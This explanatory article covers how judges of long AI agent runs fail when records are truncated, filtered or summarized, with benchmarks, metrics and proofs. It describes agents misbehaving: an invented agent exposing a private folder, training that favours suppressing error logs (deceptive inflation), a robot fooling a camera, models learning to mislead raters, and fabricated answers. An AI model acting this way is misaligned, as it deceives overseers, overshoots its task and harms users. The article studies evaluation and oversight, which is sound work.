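# Judging long AI agent runs from truncated or summarized records

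## What it means to judge an agent's run

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as clicking, typing or running a command, and using what it observes to choose the next one. An action and the observation that follows it make up a step. The full sequence of steps on one task is a run, which researchers more often call a trajectory. Judging a run means giving it a verdict or a score, most often a yes or no on whether the agent did what its user asked.

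Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, have mostly used scripts to judge runs. Each task came with a small program that checked the address of the final web page, a record in a database or the contents of a file. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes cases that scripts handle poorly. A spreadsheet can be correct with its rows in a different order, and a logo can satisfy the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Experienced reviewers can decide such cases individually, but long runs make their work expensive, so evaluators increasingly give it to language models. The judge of a run may now be a person, a model, or a larger system that includes models.

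Long runs are difficult for model judges to assess too. A model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens (word fragments or their image equivalent). When the record of a run exceeds the limit, or costs too much to read in full, somebody has to choose the judge's view, meaning the part or version of the record that the judge will get.

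### An expense report in 100 steps

In an invented example, an office worker tells an agent to enter the approved March expense claims from the shared folder into the budget workbook, export the summary sheet as a PDF, email the PDF to the finance team, and give nobody outside finance access to the claims.

The agent takes 100 steps. In steps 1 to 46 it opens claims one at a time and types the approved amounts into the workbook. Then a file fails to open because of a permissions error. At step 47 the agent changes the folder's sharing settings to give access to everyone in the company instead of just the finance team. The file opens, and the agent finishes entering the remaining claims by step 80. It exports the summary sheet as a PDF at step 84. After step 100 the screen shows an email to the finance team with the PDF attached and a notice that it was sent.

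The run failed at step 47. Lù and colleagues call this type of failure a bad side effect, meaning that the agent reaches the goal but an action nobody requested creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup. The figures that finance received are also uncertain, because the agent never opened the PDF after exporting it and none of its screenshots shows them.

Some notation helps to keep these things apart. Let g be the goal, here the instruction, and let τ be the record of the run:

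τ = (s0, a1, s1, a2, s2, …, aT, sT)

Here s0 is what the agent observed before it did anything, a1 is its first action, s1 is the observation that followed, and T is the number of steps. The expense run has T = 100, so its record holds 100 actions and 101 screenshots. The judge J receives the goal and a view φ(τ), where φ stands for whatever cutting, filtering or rewriting happens on the way, and returns a verdict:

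ŷ = J(g, φ(τ))

with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If φ leaves the record alone, then φ(τ) = τ and the judge has the full view. If φ keeps the last 20 steps, the judge gets (s80, a81, s81, …, a100, s100) and nothing earlier. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, use nearly the same formula for a judge that works from a fixed packet of material. They set it against a judge that carries out checks of its own before deciding, whose view therefore grows while it works.

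Both arguments of J matter. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction and supplied the full recording, one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, passed 98.9% of the runs, although many of them had done something other than what the instruction asked. Competent computer work looks like success to a judge that doesn't know what the user wanted.

The verdict ŷ is an estimate of the truth y, which is whether the run satisfied g. That truth depends on what happened in the world, and even people with plenty of time can find it hard to determine. Lù and colleagues began with 850 demonstrations that human annotators had recorded as successes and discarded 327 because reviewers could not resolve their doubts about them. Results also depend on the scoring method. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance drops substantially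 when it scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm.

### Five reasons the evidence goes missing

A judge can wrongly pass the expense run for different reasons. If it receives only steps 81 to 100, it sees the export and the email, finds nothing wrong with either, and never sees the sharing settings. This record has been truncated, meaning cut to a fixed size by dropping whole parts of it, usually the earlier ones. Truncation drops steps by position, regardless of what they contain.

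Selection uses a filter to score each step for relevance to the task and keeps the highest-scoring steps. In the expense run, a filter that matches the main request would look for claims, amounts, the PDF and the email. It is likely to keep step 84 but drop a page of sharing settings, which is relevant only because of the last clause of the instruction.

A summary replaces the record with new, shorter text, which makes missing evidence harder to notice than in a truncated record. It might contain the sentence "The agent resolved a permissions error and entered the remaining claims." That sentence is true and refers indirectly to step 47, but it omits how the agent resolved the error, which the judge needed to know.

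Sometimes a judge overlooks evidence that is available to it. Lù and colleagues describe a project-management task in Trello and Slack that ended with a status update posted to an all-staff channel, which was the wrong audience for the instruction given. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it, though both had access to the same record. Both judges used tools and opened only some of the screenshots (Opus 4.7 looked at about eight per run on average), so we can't tell from the verdict alone whether Opus 4.7 selected its evidence poorly and never opened the relevant screenshot, or opened it and missed the problem.

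A judge cannot verify the PDF from τ alone, however. If the workbook had not recalculated before the export, finance received the wrong totals, but τ contains no record of this. You et al. list the usual places where such facts are found: files in the workspace, database records, the results of running code, and live web pages. A judge has to open the file or query the system to learn them. The survey adds a related case, in which the missing fact concerns the wider world, such as whether a dosage in a medical report matches current prescribing information.

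Truncation, selection and summary remove evidence that is in τ, so it is missing from φ(τ). Overlooked evidence is still in φ(τ), where the judge could use it. Unrecorded evidence was never in τ. A larger context window would let the judge see step 47 but would not help with the PDF. A more capable judge might notice the sharing settings, but only if the record includes them.

### How long runs have become

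The expense run is of ordinary length. AgentHorizon, a benchmark that tests judges on recordings of people demonstrating desktop work, has a median of 121 steps per recording. A tenth of the recordings have 186 steps or more, and the longest has 358. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers runs by agents, scoring them on intermediate subgoals in desktop tasks. Its annotators answered up to four questions about each step and produced 67,264 labels on 305 tasks, or an average of about 55 steps per run.

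An overall average hides large differences in run length between models. On the same tasks, Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 31.5 steps and Minimax M3 averaged 201.3. Steps also vary in how much work they contain, because the benchmark's software lets an agent bundle several actions into one. Kimi K3 averaged only 42.2 steps per task but wrote about 126,000 tokens over those steps.

Complete records of agent runs can already be too large for many models to judge. To show their judge each whole run, Wang and colleagues had to send up to several hundred screenshots, around 500 megabytes, in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle this. Requests to Claude, Gemini and open models failed with errors about payload size, the number of images or the context window. Human annotators could read everything, but they needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label it.

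Agents will take on longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 2026, find that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR expresses such abilities as time horizons. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a 50% time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves half the time. It doesn't measure the agent's steps or running time, and it can't be converted into either at a fixed rate. The estimates are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling speed changed by less than 10% in every variation,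 but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Longer horizons still point toward longer records, since a task that takes a skilled person several days is likely to leave far more to read than one that takes an afternoon.

### What the verdicts are for

You et al. name three uses for the verdicts of model judges. Benchmarks turn them into scores for comparing models. Developers use them to filter training data, keeping the runs that pass as examples for the next model. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward, the verdict provides the reward. People can also use a judge for oversight, to check whether the agent did anything its user or operator would have stopped.

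The same mistake does different damage in benchmarking, training and oversight. If a judge passes the expense run, a benchmark overstates the agent's ability by one task. A training set gains an example in which opening a private folder to the whole company is part of a job well done, and a reward for the whole run reinforces step 47 along with the rest. In oversight, the judge has missed step 47, the one thing worth finding. Rejecting good runs also does harm. Lù and colleagues observe that it makes agents look weaker than they are and throws away useful training examples.

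### Measuring a judge

Comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted labels shows how often the judge errs. Suppose careful reviewers have sorted 100 office runs into 40 successes and 60 failures.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 18/60, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails, here 4/40, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs, here (90% + 70%)/2 = 80%. A judge that passes every run, or fails every run, has a balanced accuracy of 50% regardless of the mix of successes and failures.

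Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned the same number of passes at random. The judge and the reviewers agree on 36 + 42 = 78 runs, so p_o = 0.78. The reviewers pass 40% of the runs and the judge 54%, so p_e = 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.492. Kappa is then 0.288/0.508, or about 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can also be used to check the labels. Two people working independently on OSWorld-Pro reached a kappa of 0.987 on which subgoal a step was aimed at and 0.847 on whether that subgoal was feasible, so the correct answer is better defined for the first question than for the second.

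Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it can hide large differences between judges. On AgentHorizon's harder tasks, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each reading a compressed version of the whole run in one request, scored 77.6% and 77.4%. Qwen had a false positive rate of 38.5% and a false negative rate of 6.2%, while Gemini's were 15.3% and 30.0%. Gemini would be the better choice for someone worried about runs like the expense report, though Qwen might be preferable when good training examples are scarce.

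The share of runs that succeed also affects how useful a judge's verdicts are. If the invented judge has the same two error rates on a harder set of 100 tasks, where only 10 runs succeed, it passes 9 of the 10 successes and 27 of the 90 failures. Balanced accuracy is still 80%, but kappa falls to about 0.28, and a developer who trains on the passed runs now has three failed runs for every successful one.

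## What no judge can tell from a partial record

A more capable judge usually makes fewer mistakes, but greater ability does not reduce the mistakes caused by what the record leaves out. Anyone who knows what is missing can calculate a minimum number of these mistakes before choosing a judge.

Suppose the expense task had a second run, identical to the first except around step 47. This time the agent asks the folder's owner for access to the locked file instead of opening the folder to the whole company. The owner agrees, and the agent continues as it did in the first run. The second run is a success and the first is a failure, yet the clicks and screenshots in their last 20 steps are identical.

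### Two runs with the same view

Call the two records τ_good and τ_bad. If the judge receives the last 20 steps, then φ(τ_good) = φ(τ_bad), and so

J(g, φ(τ_good)) = J(g, φ(τ_bad))

because the judge has the same input both times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model judge may pass a run on one reading and fail it on the next. That changes little. Let q be the probability that the judge flags a run, meaning that it returns a fail, when it receives this view. Both runs produce the view, so q applies to both, and the judge's flag rates on the good run and the bad run are equal. Nothing in the proof depends on the judge's size, training or instructions.

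If a good run and a bad run produce the same partial record, the judge rejects each with the same probability q. With q = 1 it rejects both, and with q = 0 it passes both. Its balanced accuracy on the pair is (q + (1 − q))/2, which is 50% for every q. Knowing how often agents go wrong helps in choosing q. If nine of every ten runs that produce this record are good, a judge that passes them all is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify the bad one.

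Most partial records hide some failures and reveal others, which limits how accurate any judge can be. Suppose there are 100 bad runs and 100 good ones, and 30 of the bad runs each have the same partial record as a different good run. If the judge calls a shared record bad with probability q, it misses the bad run with probability 1 − q and wrongly flags the good run with probability q, so it makes one error per pair on average. Its expected false positive and false negative rates therefore add up to at least 30%, even if it judges every other run correctly, and its expected balanced accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

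A judge also can't tell from the record whether the totals in the exported PDF are right, because even the full record would be the same if they were wrong. The judge can check them by opening the file, which gives it information the record lacks.

### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test in which the right verdict on every run was known in advance. An agent handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script does this correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. Mohammadi copied these clean runs, changed one thing in each copy and replayed it, so that every observation came from the environment. The set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

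Four of the six faults leave the reply to the customer the same as in the clean run. Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The reply-only judge received the request and the final reply. The step judge received every step, with instructions to check each one against the written procedure.

Mohammadi measured recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. The paper also reports paired discrimination, which is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. A judge that flags both equally often scores 0, and a perfect judge scores +1. The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in brackets.

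| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before resolving the request | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
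| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The reply-only judge reached 74% recall on skipped eligibility checks with no information about the checks. On the 151 pairs of this type for which Mohammadi had both verdicts, the judge gave the faulty run and its original the same verdict, stated confidence and written reasons. Its recall varied only with the kinds of runs in which the faults occurred. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, and two of the faults can occur only where a refund is due. For most kinds of escalation, it flagged none of the 50 clean runs. In October Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

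The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs. To test whether this judge did better because of its instructions or because it could see the steps, Mohammadi swapped the two judges' instructions. The reply-only judge, told to check each step, still could not separate the four faults from their originals. The judge that saw all the steps but was told to assess only the reply reached +0.69. The steps were necessary, and the instruction affected how well the judge used them. Neither was enough to catch the invented promises. One reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appears nowhere in the run, and the step judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

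These runs have at most six steps and follow one script with one mistake each, and the judge has the procedure in writing, so a perfect score here predicts little about a desktop run of 100 steps. The zero does carry over to any case where two views coincide, because it follows from the proof. But Mohammadi's test cannot show how often views coincide in practice, because the method of planting faults made them coincide. When the 14B model worked as the agent on 60 requests, none of its replies matched the script's word for word. A rule-based checker, which cannot detect two of the six kinds of fault, found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these failures and the step judge flagged 6, but the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step judge.

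### What training optimizes when the evaluator sees part of the run

Mohammadi chose the planted faults in advance, but an agent in training changes in response to the judge's verdicts and can drift toward runs whose partial records look good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this drift under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs or runs, a system infers a reward from their choices, and the agent learns to earn that reward.

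Let w be everything that happened in a run, recorded or not. Its true return R(w) is the total reward that someone who knew all of w would give it. The evaluator receives only a view φ(w) and forms a belief B(w′ | φ(w)), the probability of each course of events w′ that might lie behind that view. The evaluator values the run at its average return under this belief:

R_obs(w) = Σ_w′ B(w′ | φ(w)) · R(w′)

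The evaluator compares two runs and prefers w1 to w2 with probability σ(β(R_obs(w1) − R_obs(w2))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a larger β means more consistent choices. The standard training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it recovers R_obs instead of R, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Let V(π) be the average of R(w) over the runs that π produces, and V_obs(π) the average of R_obs(w). The user wants a high V, and training selects for a high V_obs. The evaluator can value a run too highly or not highly enough, and Lang and colleagues give each error its own measure:

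E⁺(w) = max(0, R_obs(w) − R(w))

E⁻(w) = max(0, R(w) − R_obs(w))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over the runs of a policy π. The paper uses them to define two ways π can go wrong relative to a reference policy π_ref.

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and V_obs(π) > V_obs(π_ref). The policy looks better than the reference, and the evaluator overestimates it by more.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and V(π) < V(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but it is worse than the reference. It gives up real value to make its work visible.

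Neither definition involves the agent's intentions. The theorem that connects them assumes that the same events always produce the same view. If π* is best by V but not by V_obs, and π_obs is best by V_obs but not by V, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. One of the two errors is always zero, so E⁺(w) − E⁻(w) = R_obs(w) − R(w) for every run. Averaging over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = V_obs(π) − V(π). Since π_obs has the higher V_obs and the lower V, this difference is larger for π_obs than for π*. Rearranged, that is

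[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

and at least one bracket must be positive. A positive left-hand bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive right-hand bracket means overjustification.

### An installation that fails silently

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics-card drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on those cards. The attempt succeeds half the time. The total return is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the installation fails and the failure appears in the log. The agent can also add code that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way has a total return of −5, because the user dislikes the concealment as well as the failure.

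The evaluator reads only the log. If only the drivers appear in it, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failed installation. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, such a log is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to the evaluator, and the three policies compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value V | Value to the evaluator V_obs |
|---|---|---|
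| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with errors logged | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, although honest logging is better. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and hidden failures make up half of the runs, so the average overestimation, Ē⁺, is 1.5, against 0 for honest logging. This is deceptive inflation, and it occurs even though the evaluator already believes a silent log has a 1/2 chance of concealing a failure. Training selects honest logging only if that belief exceeds 5/6. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding, here 1. Lang and colleagues also trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the learned behaviour switched where the formula predicts.

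### Knowing what the view hides

Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities will get the correct average value, so V_obs(π) = V(π). In the example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hides errors would treat a silent log as certain failure, value it at −5, and get the correct average of 3. This evaluator would not need the log at all, but would have to know in advance what most evaluations are meant to find out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The same-view limit still applies within a policy, so two of its runs with the same view get the same value even if one was much worse.

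Another option is to leave the evaluator alone and tell the training system what the evaluator can see and believes. The paper tested this in four simulated settings where the standard method chose a bad policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, one of them by luck, according to the paper. It failed in the example above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average of the two returns. The true returns are 11 and 11. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, then returns of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors hidden would lead to the same choices, no matter how many comparisons the evaluator makes. A system that inferred those numbers would train the agent to hide errors.

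Cleverer feedback does not always help either. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between actions a, b and c. Action c is best, but the evaluator cannot tell its usual outcome from that of b, and c occasionally leads to the outcome of a. If the evaluator's feedback favours the outcome that b and c seem to share, training selects b, which produces it every time. If the feedback favours the outcome of a, training selects a. Neither preference leads training to select c.

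The model is greatly simplified. Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible course of events, and the worked examples have only a few states. The paper argues that its account of the human is optimistic, so real problems should be at least as bad. But the theorem applies equally whether a policy inflates its results a little or enormously, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

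### Counting missing evidence as failure

A cautious judge could fail everything it cannot verify. In the model, such an evaluator always assumes the worst events compatible with the view, so R_obs(w) is never higher than R(w) and E⁺ is zero for every run. Deceptive inflation is then impossible, and by the theorem, any remaining failure must be overjustification.

In the CUDA example, if the chance of a successful installation drops to 10%, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, with V = 1. Trying and logging errors is worth 11 − 0.9 × 15 = −2.5. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, so training selects the logged attempt. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failed one. Raising the evaluator's suspicion to 100% lowers the value they give to stopping to −5.

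An evaluator who trusts silence can also teach an agent to skip the task. In a companion example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, produces no message by default. When the evaluator was 90% confident that silence meant success, the simulated agent learned not to attempt the installation.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a strict rule means q = 1. A judge that sees only the last 20 steps of the expense task, and fails any run in which it can't check the folder's sharing settings, will fail both the run that exposed the claims and the one that asked permission. If its verdicts train the agent, the agent may learn to open the settings page before finishing. That takes little effort and would give the judge useful evidence. It would not be complete proof, because an agent that let everyone in the company read the claims for 50 steps, then restored the old settings at step 99,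 would produce the same page.

A prompt may not be enough to control whether a judge counts unseen steps for or against a run. Mohammadi explicitly told the reply-only judge that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure, but it still flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs.

### A camera angle and a time limit

People judged agents from partial records well before agents used desktops. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having non-experts compare short video clips of the agents' behaviour. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

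The clips could mislead evaluators. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and an object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. From that angle, a grasp and a near miss looked alike. The researchers kept the same kind of evaluator but added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which made the difference easier to see.

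A time limit can restrict what a judge sees even when the record is complete. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or 10 minutes to judge a program. The raters assessed outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct ones barely rose. On outputs that were wrong both before and after, their false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for question answering, with a reward model built for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The raters still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort.

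The programming result is a nearly pure example of the same-view limit. Many raters tested a program on a few simple inputs instead of working through its code, and the training reward imitated this by checking only the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model wrote some wrong programs that passed all of a rater's three to five tests, whereas the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. A rater who relies on those tests cannot distinguish such a program from a correct one.

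Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found in the original code that the reward model never received the story that the questions were about. The model in training received a copy cut so heavily that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance to learn to be right and was left to learn to be persuasive. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model with a longer context window and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. They tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

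Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They wrote that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs is common in training software. Their paper had not mentioned either choice, which weakens it as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is still a useful demonstration of training against a judge that lacks the evidence. However, the trained model lacked most of the evidence too, whereas an agent knows what it did during its run.

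The critique's own explanation seems incomplete. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking (a rising reward while accuracy falls) entirely to the missing text. Yet when they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not learn the right answers, but the fall in accuracy seems to have also depended on the older model or one of the smaller changes. They did not have the computing budget to find out which.

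## Showing the judge only the last steps or the most relevant ones

Developers who build judges for web and desktop agents usually shorten the record before a model reads it. Some send only the end of the run, some send the parts that a filter rates as relevant, and others condense the whole run to a fixed length. In the expense run, the agent opened a private folder to the whole company at step 47 of 100, so whether the judge can catch the failure depends largely on which method the developer uses.

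### Keeping the end of the run

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge the user's instruction, a text list of every action and only the final screenshot. In the notation used earlier, φ(τ) = (a1, a2, …, aT, sT). Adding earlier screenshots had not helped in their early tests, and they attributed this to the models' weak handling of long inputs.

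The best version of the judge agreed with the checking scripts of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, on 82.1% of runs. The agent being judged succeeded on only 15.6% of WebArena tasks, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the scripts about 84% of the time. On Android phone tasks, the best version agreed with people's verdicts on 92.9% of runs.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how a judge's agreement with people changes with the number of screenshots the judge sees. The judge, GPT-4V, received the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, but no list of actions. The study compared its verdicts on 300 tasks with those of people who had the complete runs.

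| Screenshots the judge received | Runs it passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Agreement rose each time the judge saw more screenshots. With the full run, the judge agreed with the human annotators as closely as they had agreed with one another before discussion (0.70 in both cases). The judge passed about ten percentage points fewer runs when it saw one screenshot than when it saw them all, so on balance it counted missing evidence against the agent.

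Pan and colleagues found no benefit from showing the judge earlier screenshots, while He and colleagues found a clear benefit. This may be because Pan and colleagues' judge also saw a list of the agent's actions. A judge that can read that the agent chose a date and pressed "Search" has less need of the screenshots. He and colleagues' WebVoyager judge had only the screenshots and the agent's own account. Neither team tested this explanation.

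He and colleagues also stopped their agent after 15 steps, so even their full view was short. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the WebVoyager judge as sending all the screenshots up to a maximum, and only the last ones, 30 by default, for longer runs. In the expense run, those are s71 to s100, which leaves out step 47.

### Keeping what a filter rates as relevant

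Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge to avoid both a view that is too short and a view that overloads the model. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge works in three stages:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points, using only requirements that the instruction states.
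2. A model describes each screenshot separately and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot rated 3 or higher.
3. A model reads the instruction, the key points, the full list of actions and the kept screenshots with the reasons for keeping them, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because agents make things up. One agent, asked for Nissans and Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, returned a list that included cars in Wisconsin and California.

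Later descriptions of WebJudge differ on how many screenshots it keeps. Rosset and colleagues give a cap of 5 in one place and a range of roughly 30 to 50 in another. Xue and colleagues mention only the threshold and no cap. By their description, a run with 80 relevant screens would send 80 screenshots to the final stage, so the method limits how much the judge sees only when most of the run is irrelevant.

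Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with Pan's final-screenshot judge and He's WebVoyager judge on runs by several web agents. On the five agents that all three judges scored, with GPT-4o as the model in every judge, average agreement with people was 82.9% for WebJudge, 78.4% for the final-screenshot judge and 73.9% for the WebVoyager judge. So the final-screenshot judge, which is given one screenshot plus the actions, did better than the WebVoyager judge, which is given all the screenshots but not the actions. The order of those two reversed on runs by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which often took more than 100 screenshots. On those runs, agreement was 81.8% for WebJudge, 76.7% for the WebVoyager judge and 71.7% for the final-screenshot judge.

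Developers still use this method. *StructAgent* (2026) paired a WebJudge-style judge with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 150 runs. They matched on 129. The judge wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14, which the paper reports as 4.7% and 9.3%. Those are shares of all 150 runs. The false positive rate must be higher than 4.7%, because it divides the 7 wrong passes by only the runs that actually failed. If half of the runs had failed, it would be 7/75, or 9.3%.

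On the expense run, WebJudge has a fair chance of keeping the screenshot of the sharing settings. The instruction bars anyone outside finance from accessing the claims, so this should become a key point, and a model given that key point may well rate the screenshot at 3 or higher. But the model has to judge whether a screenshot shows steps or evidence that the task needs, and opening the folder to everyone was not a step the task needed. It also rates each screenshot on its own, and a settings page that reads "Everyone at the company" doesn't show whether the agent chose that setting or found it there. If the user had assumed privacy without mentioning it in the instruction, there would be no key point about it, and the settings page would look like a detour.

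### A quota for each requirement

The main contribution of Rosset and colleagues is a judge called the Universal Verifier. Where WebJudge asks how relevant a screenshot is to the task, the verifier asks how relevant it is to each requirement. Its main steps, applied to the expense run, are these:

1. A model reads the instruction, but not the run, and writes a rubric, a list of N separate criteria worth points. For the expense task the criteria might be correct amounts, an exported summary, an email to finance, and no access for anyone else.
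2. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion. The result is a relevance matrix R with T + 1 rows and N columns, here 101 × 4.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k screenshots with the highest ratings. Later screenshots win ties. Once a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the verifier can drop earlier ones rated below 5.
4. A model examines each kept screenshot and writes down the evidence it contains for that criterion.
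5. A model removes criteria that turned out not to apply. "If there are no flights, say so" creates a requirement only if there are no flights.
6. A model scores the rubric from the agent's text actions alone, then again with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. A difference between the two scores can expose an invention.
7. A model looks for side effects that the rubric has not already penalised.
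8. A model gives the pass-or-fail verdict, separately from a score for how well the agent worked, and locates any failures.

Quotas matter because the expense run contains dozens of screens full of claims and amounts, which could fill a single ranked list of the 20 most relevant screenshots. The verifier instead reserves some places for "correct amounts", where those screens compete with one another, and others for access, where the sharing page has little competition.

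The rule also works when an agent opens the folder at step 47 and restores the old settings at step 99. The later page would probably get the highest rating for the access criterion, but the rule should also keep the earlier one if its rating is at least 5 and k is larger than 1.

The verifier still examines only some screenshots closely. In a typical run that Rosset and colleagues describe, with 47 screenshots, three criteria and k = 5, it closely examined 10 different screenshots and only rated the other 37. The matrix has no column for a requirement that the user never wrote down, so finding it is left to the search for side effects. That search catches some cases, such as an agent that was asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part and put the part in a shopping cart.

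A wrong selection can also make the verifier too strict. Its scoring rules treat a claim with no supporting evidence as a fabrication, which counts as a failure. If the filter drops the only screenshot showing a price, the verifier could treat a correctly reported price as a fabrication.

### Spending a fixed budget on signs of failure

Agents that work through text commands leave logs instead of screenshots, and a few huge outputs often make up most of a log. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which fits any log into 50,000 characters and sends it to a model in one request.

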